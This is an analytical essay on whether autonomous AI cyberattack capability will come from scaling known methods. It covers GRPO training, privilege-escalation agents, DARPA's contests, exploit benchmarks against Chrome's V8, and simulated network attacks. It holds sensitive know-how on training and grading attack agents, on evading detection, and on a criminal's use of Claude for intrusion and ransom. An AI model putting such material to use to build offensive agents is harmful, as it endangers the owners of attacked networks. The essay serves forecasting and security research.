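(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and ρᵢₜ is the new probability of its t-th token divided by the old one. The clip function limits the size of the change. If ε is 0.2, the formula gives no further credit for making a token from a successful attempt more likely once its probability has risen by 20%, or for making a token from a failure less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%. This keeps eight attempts at one task from changing the model too much. The original version also had a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and some other later work leave out.

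In the original experiments, a second neural network scored the model's answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that network with a fixed check, such as whether a test passes. The model can then no longer get high scores by exploiting the network's errors, although it can still exploit a badly written test.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If the model ran ten useless commands before finding the right one, all eleven receive +1.73. Useless commands also appear in failed attempts, so their credit tends to cancel out over many groups, but longer tasks need more attempts for this to happen.

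GRPO dates from 2024, so it was not among the known methods of 2022, but it is better described as an ordinary efficiency improvement than as a breakthrough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes it as inspired by an older algorithm, PPO, and lists memory savings among its benefits, because it doesn't need an additional network to estimate how well an attempt is going.

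### Why the starting model matters

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so is the mean. Each advantage is then 0 divided by a standard deviation of 0, which software that implements the method treats as 0. The update therefore leaves the model unchanged, however close any attempt came to succeeding, and the computation used for all eight is wasted. The same happens if all eight succeed.

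If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That is 90% for a task the model solves a quarter of the time. For a task it solves once in 1,000 attempts, it is 0.8%, so the model learns nothing from more than 99 groups in 100. *DeepSeekMath* used larger groups of 64 attempts per question, which would raise the 0.8% to about 6%. More compute can therefore partly make up for a weak starting model, but not for one that never succeeds.

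Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, applied this kind of training to one stage of an attack, privilege escalation on Linux machines. They started with Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model small enough for a consumer graphics card, and tested it on 12 practice scenarios kept out of training. Its success rate within 20 rounds of commands was 40.8%. They first trained it to imitate successful attempts by a stronger model. They explain that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occasionally succeeds. Imitation raised the rate to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning with a method resembling GRPO then raised it to 93.3%. They estimate that all the training cost about $121.

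The trained model's remaining failures all came from one scenario, which involved a type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of training. The model succeeded in 2 of 10 runs of that scenario, while Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model without the special training, succeeded in all 10. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the background knowledge, and that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model learned in pretraining.

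*DeepSeekMath* reports a similar pattern in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often. But when the model answered each question many times, the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. The researchers concluded that the training had made the model more reliable but apparently not more capable. They suspected that their set-up, which used familiar questions and a simple way of sampling answers, contributed to this, so the result may not hold for larger training runs.

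If it does hold, scaling reinforcement learning alone would make AI attackers more reliable but teach them no new skills, which would have to come from larger or better pretraining. This is compatible with the scaling view, since larger pretraining runs are also scaling, but they are an expensive way to add a missing skill.

### How this differs from AlphaZero

A language model trained with GRPO starts with knowledge learned from human text, whereas AlphaZero started with random parameters. GRPO training needs a task and a way to check the results, but no opponent, so it doesn't automatically provide practice matched to the model's current ability, as self-play does.

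GRPO also omits AlphaZero's tree search. It runs each attempt from beginning to end and compares only the results. The group's mean reward replaces v, AlphaZero's estimate of how the game will end. GRPO seems to lose little performance from this replacement, at least in theory, because *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that with enough data it performs as well as an ideal method that has access to a value function.

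*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a search inspired by AlphaZero among DeepSeek's failed attempts. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess, and the researchers found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search. This failure is evidence against the 2022 version of the no-breakthrough argument, which relied on AlphaZero's method, but it doesn't affect the scaling version.

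Tree search may still come back into use. *DeepSearch* (2025) added it to training with verifiable rewards because models had stopped improving for lack of exploration. The method achieved a record average score in mathematics for models with 1.5 billion parameters and used 5.7 times fewer processor hours. Search of this kind was already known in 2022, so its return would not mean that a breakthrough had been needed.

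### Trying, checking and correcting

A trained model can also use a checker while it works and revise its plan after each failure. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on 200 tasks taken from real flaws in open-source software. For each task, the agent received the code and a description of a known flaw, and had to produce an input that crashed the program. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 throughout.

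| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% |
| Eight separate attempts | 63.0% |
| Up to eight attempts, each using feedback from the last | 77.0% |
| The same, with a second model trained to plan | 84.5% |

If the agent had a 23.5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 88% of them in eight separate attempts. It solved 63%, so it must solve some tasks easily and hardly ever solve others by repetition alone. Feedback helped it with some of the hard tasks, and with feedback it needed fewer than half as many attempts in total (753 instead of 1,600).

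Du and colleagues trained the planning model with GRPO, in groups of eight. The planning model also raised the scores of two other models whose parameters they left unchanged. They concluded that the main difficulty was choosing what to try next, an important skill that premise 1 leaves out. Reading code, using tools and persisting are not enough if the plan is bad. But known methods improved planning too, so the omission does little to weaken the conclusion.

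Feedback may also explain why the AI bug reports that software maintainers receive have become more accurate. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* (2026), people in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot to look for bugs in a file, and most of the resulting reports were worthless. Agents that test their own findings do better. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, wrote that the Linux kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year, worthless AI reports raised this to about ten a week. By early 2026 the list was receiving between five and ten a day, most of them correct. More people were probably also using AI to look for flaws, so the count can't show how much of the change came from better models.

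### Who holds the view

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. It contains the clearest statement of the view that an AI can become good at cyberattacks without developers aiming for that. It says the training environments that teach its fictional AI, Agent-1, to program and use the web "also make it a good hacker". This claim is part of a forecast, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not test it.

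Ptacek expects leading models to do most of the work of finding flaws. In his words, "You can't design a better problem for an LLM agent than exploitation research." He cites Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which he takes to mean that data and compute matter and specialised human expertise doesn't. He had expected AI flaw-finding to need purpose-built analysis tools. Then he heard from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, whose team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 serious flaws. A short script gave the model the same simple request for each file in a project, then had it check its own reports. Ptacek puts the success rate of this process at almost 100%, but gives no supporting data.

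Several experienced colleagues agreed with the direction of Ptacek's forecast but disputed the details. One thought that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find, and that the advantage would go to people who gave agents specialised analysis tools. That would make engineering the limiting factor. Another pointed out that experts never write down many of their techniques, so a model trained on text may not have learned them. Ptacek replied that most exploit development isn't new science, and that the flaws with the most impact in his career tended to be boring.

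*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), by the security researcher Sean Heelan, applies the scaling view to test-time compute. Heelan proposes assuming that the limit on a state's or group's ability to attack will soon be "their token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". He gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked for exploits under six sets of conditions. GPT-5.2 succeeded under all six and Opus 4.5 under four. Under the hardest conditions, the successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan also cites OpenAI's report that its agent Aardvark finds more and better bugs as it uses more tokens.

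He adds that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of a major web browser. The agents also used known gaps in the program's protections rather than finding new ways to defeat them. Human exploit writers usually do the same, so this is only weak evidence that the agents lack some essential skill. But because the agents used known gaps, the experiment provides little evidence about OpenAI's whole-attack condition, which requires novel strategies.

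Schneier's position has become bolder. By 2023, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, he held that AI hackers need no breakthrough technologies because the main pieces already exist. In 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents were improving at every phase of an attack faster than most people had expected. They listed four ways an agent can be useful (speed, scale, scope and sophistication) and wrote that "there is every indication that they will eventually excel at all four".

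Their evidence came from the summer of 2025. The AI company XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 of them. Teams in a DARPA contest found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand.

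These cases show that AI systems of 2025 were already useful at several stages of an attack. They don't show how much of that usefulness came from better models and how much from better harnesses, and Adkins and colleagues don't discuss what further training would achieve. They write that agents sometimes surpass elite hackers, but a few paragraphs later that the most skilled humans will probably keep an edge for now. They describe their predictions about how attack and defence will develop as speculation.

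### Does general training carry over?

If general training produces attack skill, attack skill and general ability should improve together. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated in February that the length of security task that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For ordinary software tasks, measurements by the non-profit METR implied a doubling every 4.2 months. General training would explain the similar rates, but so would AI companies adding security exercises to their training. AISI's tasks also concentrate on skills close to programming.

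Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, succeeded in all 120 runs of the privilege-escalation tests without the special training that Normann and colleagues gave their own model. This shows that such a model can have the skill, but Anthropic may have trained it on security tasks too, so the skill may have been intended. Among the other models, size did not reliably predict success. Qwen3 8B did worse than the 4B model, and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 52.5% within 20 rounds, though it reached 92.5% within 60.

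In a more controlled test of whether one skill carries over to another, *DeepSeekMath* found that training on program code slightly improved a small model's mathematics. The researchers trained one copy of the model on code and another on general text, then trained both on the same mathematical text. The copy that had seen code solved 21.9% of a set of school-level problems, against 19.1% for the other. But related text did not always help, since adding a large number of scientific papers to the training of similar models brought no clear gain and sometimes made them worse.

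### What checkable exercises leave out

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that real attacks require only tasks a computer can check. According to Heelan, to turn tokens into results, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help and have a fast, accurate way to verify it. Finding flaws and writing exploits meet both conditions, because the agent can practise on its own copy of the software.

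Heelan also distinguishes the stages of an attack that involve some searching inside the victim's network, where a wrong action can end the operation. These include gaining entry, moving between machines, keeping access and removing data. He thinks his experiments provide less evidence about these stages, because an agent can't simply use more tokens to explore more possibilities.

A simple calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the agent expelled with probability d. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or is thrown out succeeds with probability

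p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1) and there are no defenders, an agent that makes 50 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also carries a 20% risk of expulsion, that chance can't exceed 36%, no matter how many attempts the agent can make. Raising it further requires an agent that chooses better actions or is less likely to be detected when it fails. A better model might do both, so scaling up training could still help even where giving the same model more attempts would not.

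Exercises can also teach the wrong habits. When Normann and colleagues trained agents with a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the agents often tried familiar exploits before seeing any evidence that the machine was vulnerable. As this training continued, success on new practice machines fell from 90% to 75%, while success on the training machines stayed high. On a monitored network, the same habit would set off needless alarms. Every machine in the test had a weakness, so the researchers did not measure whether the agent would recognise a secure machine and stop.

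AISI's tests have similar gaps. Its simulated networks lack defenders, and its short tasks cover only some of the skills used in a real attack. Models did better on the networks when given more tokens, but Heelan argues that capture-the-flag tasks, artificial data and old flaws are weak evidence of whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He urged laboratories to use very large token budgets on targets such as Firefox and publish the results even if they found nothing.

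For the stages of an attack inside a victim's network, Heelan suggests watching whether AI can automate the work of engineers who keep large online services running. Like intruders, these engineers work on live systems where one mistake, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. If companies succeed in selling agents that do this job with general-purpose models, Heelan expects the same models could probably handle much of an intruder's work. When he wrote, he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

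## The view that more than scaling is needed

Critics of the scaling view make two separate claims. The engineering claim is that known methods can produce a capable attacker, but only if experts build analysis tools, practice targets and graders for the model. The research claim is that no known training method produces certain abilities that a serious attack requires. Only the research claim implies that a breakthrough is needed. But if the engineering claim is right, a capable cyberattack AI will still arrive only as fast as experts can build those tools, targets and graders.

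### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Supporters of the engineering claim can point to machines that hacked without human help before large language models existed. In August 2016 the American military's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven systems attacked flaws in each other's programs and repaired their own. They played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to the contest archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The winner was Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure.

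According to Musca's account of the contest, Mayhem found flaws by directed fuzzing and symbolic execution, and repaired programs by patching or recompiling them. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and, at each decision in the program, solves for an input that would send it down a chosen path. Suppose a program reaches a faulty section only if a 32-bit number x satisfies 3x + 7 = 3,007. A fuzzer guessing at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion per attempt, while symbolic execution can solve the equation to get x = 1,000. But the number of paths can double at every decision, so 30 decisions may leave about a billion paths to solve for. Fuzzing is much faster on simple code, so it made sense to use both.

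ForAllSecure's engineers spent thousands of hours over two years extending Mayhem for the contest, one of them wrote in the company's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*. Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* that Mayhem led for most of the final and won despite crashing more than halfway through.

Mayhem then competed against human teams in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and came last of 15. It scored 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, according to the organisers' *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (LegitBS, 2016). The organisers added that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

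Players and Mayhem's builders explained on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the comparison was uneven. DARPA's final had roughly 100 programs, mostly easy or medium, while DEF CON had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. The network records that Mayhem received at DEF CON also had the sender and receiver swapped. Human players saw the mistake and reversed the labels, but Mayhem "never really understood that at all", according to its team captain, Alex Rebert, who spent a night correcting for it by hand. Mayhem did exploit a small flaw that the winning team had thought too awkward to pursue.

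Mayhem could beat experts at a task its designers had prepared it for, but a swapped label disabled part of it. Another player pointed out that such tools recognised flaws only because people had programmed in the signs to look for. He added that methods of exploiting flaws changed every year, so people had to keep updating the system.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, allowed teams to add language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, contrasts the real open-source software used in this contest with the simplified programs and contrived computer architecture used in 2016. The systems had to find and repair flaws. An input that crashed the program counted as proof of a flaw, so the contest didn't test whether a system could take control of anything.

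In the August 2025 final, the seven systems together found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average cost of about $152 per task can only cover running the systems, since teams had two years to build them. Adkins et al. and Cybersecurity Dive mention four hours of computing, but the final ran for about 143 hours.

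That longer figure comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, who studied the code of all seven systems and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers had been on the winning team. They count 25 real flaws that nobody had planted, while DARPA counted 18.

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel and added language models in different ways. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran many independent methods side by side, including eight different repair agents. Trail of Bits, which came second, had its experts divide the workflow into small, well-defined steps and deliberately avoided the most powerful reasoning models. Theori, which came third, left most decisions to its system's agents.

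Reliability explained most of the gap in scores. One of the programs, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this crashed the second- and third-placed systems, which scored little afterwards. Another system failed permanently when the machine assigning its tasks ran out of memory.

To find out how hard the flaws were to find, the researchers ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without any language model, under laboratory conditions. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. These were 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats. Six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and the researchers give language models most of the credit. They still think a system that only applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in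 the top three.

They also gave the flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It repaired 33, but experts found that 38% of its patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong. The two highest-scoring contest systems had error rates of 16% and 21%. Those systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs or had a model review it, so the difference suggests that careful engineering reduces such errors. But the contest systems didn't all attempt the same repairs, and nobody has moved their techniques to a single platform to measure what each contributes.

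The contest is good evidence that the models of 2025 needed a lot of engineering around them, but weaker evidence that later models will. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler designs, though they also expect language models to keep hallucinating, which would keep conventional tools useful. The short script Carlini's team used with Claude Opus 4.6 is already far simpler than any finalist's design.

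### Why a crash is too weak a reward

Engineering may matter more in training, where someone has to build the exercises. Yan writes in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that each exercise needs an isolated target, inputs that set the difficulty, tools and a grader. The grader is the hardest part to get right, according to David Brumley, whose team won the 2016 contest and who is now chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd.

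*Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) starts from two practical requirements. The target must behave the same way every time, because a different version of the operating system can change whether an attack works. The agent must also prove its success by doing something a computer can check, because models readily produce false reports of success.

A crash meets both requirements, but rewarding every crash equally teaches the agent too little. Real programs contain several flaws, and the agent can earn the same reward repeatedly by finding the easiest one. Under GRPO, once every attempt in a group crashes the program through that flaw, the agent learns nothing more from the program, however many flaws remain. Telling the agent which flaw to find prevents this but removes most of the searching that the training was supposed to teach.

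Brumley's solution is to have the agent audit the whole program. The agent can submit any number of inputs meant to crash it, and the grader scores them on recall, the share of the program's known flaws that the agent found, and precision, the share of submissions that are valid. He describes the two as multiplying but gives no full formula. Suppose a program has four known flaws and an agent submits five inputs, of which three trigger one flaw, one triggers another and one does nothing. If repeats count as valid, recall is 2/4, precision is 4/5 and the product is 0.4. If the input that did nothing had instead exposed a previously unknown flaw, the list of known flaws would grow to five. Recall would then be 3/5, precision 1 and the product 0.6.

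This works only if the grader can tell whether two crashes have the same cause. The AI Cyber Challenge included five separate flaws in one long function, and several teams' software failed to tell them apart. Designers can't avoid this problem by choosing programs with exactly one flaw, because they may not know about every flaw. Brumley reports that half of the Cyber Grand Challenge's hand-made programs contained flaws their makers didn't know about, even though the contest cost about $60 million to design.

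He also wants training to reward steps beyond the crash. A crash shows that something went wrong in the program, but an attacker usually needs to control the program, which takes several more steps. If there are five such steps, each with a 20% chance of success once the agent has completed the one before, the agent completes all five in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of attempts. Only 0.26% of groups of eight attempts would then contain a full success. If the grader also rewards the first step, 83% of groups contain at least one rewarded attempt, so known training methods can make progress on a problem that would otherwise give them almost no signal.

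Brumley concludes that security expertise remains the limiting factor. Experts have to build the grader, read the agent's records for signs of cheating or memorisation, and decide what to do about valid flaws that nobody expected. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since he supplies training exercises to AI companies. He says he provides some of them with up to 10,000 exercises a month, which no team could build by hand, so software must already be doing most of the routine work.

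Brumley's argument is compatible with the scaling view, because adding exercises counts as scaling. But if good exercises are scarcer than processors, a forecaster who extrapolates only from spending on processors will expect a capable cyberattack AI too soon.

### The model or the harness

Brumley's own measurements suggest that the model matters more than the harness once training is over. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far AI agents could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs sent by websites. V8 is a hardened target, and the researchers left all its defences on. They gave every model the same six tools, a description of the flaw, the official fix and 300 turns. An automatic grader checked 16 levels of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

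The eight publicly available models routinely caused crashes, but none reached the top level with the standard harness. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public, reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws. Since the harness was the same, the difference must come from the model.

Changing the harness had a smaller effect. GPT-5.5 reached the top level on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own harness. Coaching during the task helped some models and hurt others. Lee and Brumley conclude that coaching and better context management can save time and money but don't seem to determine what a model can do.

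The exact scores are uncertain. Brumley gave different figures in his talk, 30 of 41 for Mythos and 68% for GPT-5.5, and no published account explains the discrepancy. But both sets of figures show that a model can do this work without an elaborate harness.

This counts against the claim that capable attackers need expert-built harnesses. It doesn't weaken the claim about training, because the experiment can't show how many expert-built exercises were used to train Mythos. The agents also started from a known flaw, so they met only part of OpenAI's exploit condition, which also requires finding the flaw.

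### Keeping a plan for weeks

The claim that new research is needed is harder to establish, because it requires showing both that agents lack an ability and that more training with known methods won't supply it. Security researchers offer plenty of evidence that agents' abilities are weak, but they seldom argue that known methods can't improve them.

Long operations are the most common example. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive skills, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between branches of a plan or recover from their own errors. Its test has three levels: one task, one path through an attack, and a whole campaign with several possible paths. The company builds the scenarios from real incidents and keeps them private so that models can't have memorised them. It also checks for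 plans that lead nowhere and actions based on a false idea of the system's current state.

Scores on single tasks show little of this weakness. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. But the CyScenarioBench article is a working draft that reports no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was or how fast it is closing. The security firm SpecterOps similarly claims in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that current models struggle with long-term reasoning in real company networks, though that page advertises the firm's own test networks.

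Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, gives a reason to expect their weakness on long tasks to last. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step, its chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ. His argument is about how language models generate text in general. If it is extended to cyberattacks, a model with a 1% error rate per step would complete a 1,000-step operation about 0.004% of the time.

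But an agent sees the results of its commands and can correct itself. If it repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage, its chance becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

With the same error rate and number of steps, the agent succeeds 37% of the time if it repairs 90% of its errors, and 90% of the time if it repairs 99%. LeCun's argument therefore also depends on the assumption that known training can't make agents much better at recovering from errors. Irregular reports that agents recover badly, but this doesn't show that known training can't fix the problem.

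Long operations also produce few results to train on. If a practice operation lasts three weeks and ends in one success or failure, 1,000 simulated networks running at once produce only about 17,000 results a year. Developers can shorten practice operations by skipping the waiting time or by training on parts of an operation, so the obstacle may be expense rather than a missing method.

### Staying unnoticed by people who adapt

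According to Irregular, a real intrusion differs from a series of exercises partly because the attacker has to be alert to detection. An agent has to judge when moving to another machine is worth the risk, and change its story when an employee becomes suspicious. CyScenarioBench therefore includes simulated employees who vary in caution and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. *PACEbench*, another test of attacking agents, criticizes earlier tests for lacking real-world complexity, so it adds defended targets.

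The argument that a capable cyberattack AI needs new research rests on two problems with training. People change their defences after seeing an attack, so an agent trained against last year's defences will face different ones. In a real network, the agent also gets no reliable signal that it has gone undetected.

In a simulation, both problems have a known solution, which is to train the attacker against a defender that also learns, much as AlphaZero trained against itself. The simulation can record every detection and report it to the attacker. But the attacker would learn to deceive a program, and the same tricks may not work on a suspicious administrator who telephones a colleague. Experiments are needed to show whether the skill carries over, and so far this uncertainty is no reason to think that a breakthrough is required.

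### Learning during an operation

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can learn from an operation only through its notes and its context (the text it can take into account at one time).

Mayhem couldn't learn in this way, so it had trouble with the swapped labels. Rebert attributed the trouble to machines being "not very flexible" and concluded that it is valuable to keep people involved. A language-model agent should do better, because it can read an unexpected record and reason about what has gone wrong. The agents in the experiment by Du and colleagues solved more tasks when they had feedback from earlier attempts.

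That experiment allowed at most eight attempts at each task, whereas an AI intruder in a large network may collect far more information than fits in its context. If it leaves something important out of its notes, it loses that information. Irregular's test checks for this kind of drift, and Silver and Sutton asked for new research on agents that learn over long periods. But they were writing about AI in general, and an attack may need much less learning than they had in mind.

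### Inventing a new class of attack

Most new attacks exploit a familiar kind of mistake in a new place. Occasionally researchers discover a new kind, such as the one behind Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018 that take advantage of the way processors run some instructions early to save time. A sceptic can accept that AI will find thousands of familiar mistakes and still doubt that it will discover a new kind like this.

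Brumley comes close to this position in a TechNadu interview, *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*. He says that AI can be smart only about things it has been trained on, and that people supply the creativity needed to approach known problems in new ways and adapt to unknown ones. Gary Marcus has long argued more broadly that neural networks are unreliable when a case differs too much from their training examples. His argument has to be extended to cover hacking, and it leaves open how much a new class of attack would differ from a model's training data.

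Brumley's test results count against part of what he told TechNadu. For one of the V8 flaws, Mythos took a route that experts had considered impractically difficult and that differed substantially from the published one. For another, it succeeded on a type of processor where the team's expert had doubted that an attack was possible. Brumley presents these cases as evidence that the model wasn't just repeating public solutions, though none of the flaws was new and he can't rule out that related material was in its training data. The cases show creativity in approaching known problems, but not a new class of attack.

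A capable attacker may not need one, since in Ptacek's experience high-impact flaws tend to be boring. OpenAI's whole-attack condition requires novel strategies, but an agent could meet it by combining familiar techniques in a new way. The other three abilities matter more. An agent could meet Bar 1 without any of them, because mistakes matter less on a weak, unwatched network and the attack may take only hours. Large hardened networks are more likely to require long plans and learning during the attack, and Bar 3 requires an agent to avoid or outlast the people trying to stop it.

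### What would refute each claim

Each claim about a missing ability is useful to a forecaster only if some observation could show it to be false.

| Allegedly missing ability | Observation that would refute the claim | Result that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a coherent plan for weeks | An agent completes, without human help, an operation that takes skilled people several weeks, in an unfamiliar network, and recovers from its own serious mistakes | Many short attacks in a row, or a long attack in which a person revises the plan |
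| Acting unnoticed against people who adapt | An agent repeatedly reaches its goal in live exercises against skilled defenders who don't know when it will attack and can change their defences between attempts | Evading a fixed set of detection tools, or a network that nobody is watching |
| Learning during an operation | An agent improves at attacking a system built specially for the test, without retraining, and gets worse again when testers erase its notes and context | Success at the first attempt with a technique it already knew |
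| Inventing a new class of attack | Independent experts confirm that an agent's attack relies on a principle nobody had described before and works against several unrelated products | A new flaw of a familiar kind, or a new route through a known flaw |

Tests on real systems are better suited to producing such observations than exercises with planted flaws. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, for example, models attack real phones, databases and networks that keep their normal defences, without being told where to look, so they can't succeed by recognising a planted flaw.

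An agent could refute one of these claims by demonstrating the supposedly missing ability, but a breakthrough may still have been necessary if its developer used a secret new technique. To show that known methods were enough, the developer would have to disclose how it trained the model, or others would have to reproduce the result with published techniques.

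## Whether an agent can learn to attack from reward alone

Researchers were testing something close to Wittkotter's argument several years before he made it. Since 2018 they have used reinforcement learning to train attack agents in simulated networks, starting from random behaviour and without a language model. The agents often learned to win, but the simulators left out most of what makes a network harder than a board game.

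### How a network differs from a board game

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute reviewed this research in a report on autonomous cyber defence. They call chess and Go very simple games for a learning program, partly because the information the program receives is certain to be accurate.

| | Board game | Real network | Typical research simulator |
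|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Complete and fixed | The effect of an action depends on software versions and settings that the attacker may not know | The designer writes the rules |
| Full view of the state | Yes | The attacker sees only what it has discovered, and some of that may be a decoy | Partial, though some designers give the agent a map |
| Fixed set of actions | At most 361 moves in Go | Any command the attacker can type | Usually dozens or hundreds |
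| Cheap resets | Instant | Impossible on the victim's machines, slow on a copy | Instant |
| Frequent reward | Every game ends in a result | Most untrained attempts achieve nothing | Often points for each captured machine |
| Opponent through self-play | The same program plays both sides | Attack and defence are different jobs | A scripted opponent or none |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Attack and defence need two learners instead of one, but researchers already know how to train two programs against each other. A large number of actions can also be manageable. CSET calculates that ten computers, each with ten programs that have ten security settings, give a defender 1,000 possible actions, about three times as many as in Go. A program that beat experts at the video game Dota 2 handled about 80,000. A command line is harder, because 95 printable characters make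 nearly 4 × 10³⁹ commands of 20 characters, almost all of them meaningless.

Resets matter because these methods need so much practice. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2019) compared a simulated network with real software running on virtual machines. On a laptop, the simulator handled at least 17,000 actions a second. The virtual machines managed about four scans a second, and a single exploit took three to five seconds. Matching one second of simulated practice on the virtual machines would therefore take over an hour if every action were a scan, and at least 14 hours if every action were an exploit.

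### The arithmetic of sparse reward

Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions at every step, and the only reward comes after one correct sequence of ten. An agent acting at random finds it with probability (1/100)¹⁰, or on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. At 126,000 actions a second, the highest speed Schwartz measured, 10²⁰ attempts would take about 250 million years.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no reward to learn from until it first succeeds. Some methods add a bonus for trying something new, which spreads the search more evenly but still leaves 10²⁰ sequences to search.

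In the earlier language model example, an agent that already knows enough to get each step right half the time succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. The simulator could run those attempts in a tenth of a second. Virtual machines performing four actions a second would take about 43 minutes, which is still short enough that such an agent could learn on real software and might not need a simulator.

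The figure of 10²⁰ applies only if one mistake ruins the whole attempt. If the agent can repeat a step until it works and keep what it has gained, each step takes 100 tries on average and the whole sequence takes only 1,000. Networks often allow this, since a captured machine usually stays captured while the intruder works on the next one.

Detection removes much of this advantage. If each failed action carries a 10% risk of expulsion, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the random agent about a 9% chance of completing a given step. Its chance of completing all ten is about 1 in 24 billion, compared with 39% for the agent with the 50% prior.

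Wittkotter proposed that an agent avoid detection by practising in private first, so his argument depends on what agents learn in simulators and how much of it still works outside them.

### What agents learned in simulators

Schwartz built his Network Attack Simulator for a bachelor's thesis at the University of Queensland, under the supervision of Hanna Kurniawati. He knew of no earlier study that had applied reinforcement learning to automated penetration testing. He used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it makes the correction

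Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The value of reaching an important machine thus spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the actions that lead there. Schwartz tried two versions that stored the estimates in a table and a "deep" version that computed them with a neural network.

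His three main test networks each had 16 machines and five exploitable services, which gave the agent 160 possible scans and exploits. The agent earned 10 points for capturing either of the two machines that held valuable data and lost one point for every action. After two minutes of training, or about 4,000 practice attacks, the deep version succeeded in all 30 test runs on each network. The table versions completed about 170,000 to 270,000 practice attacks in the same two minutes and succeeded in at least 90% of runs.

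But random actions also succeeded in 40%, 53% and 97% of runs on the three networks. The agent could try up to 500 actions in each run, mistakes did no lasting harm, and it needed to capture only three machines. Training mainly made the attacks shorter. Judging by the scores, the deep version's best runs took three or four actions, while the best random runs took 69 to 197.

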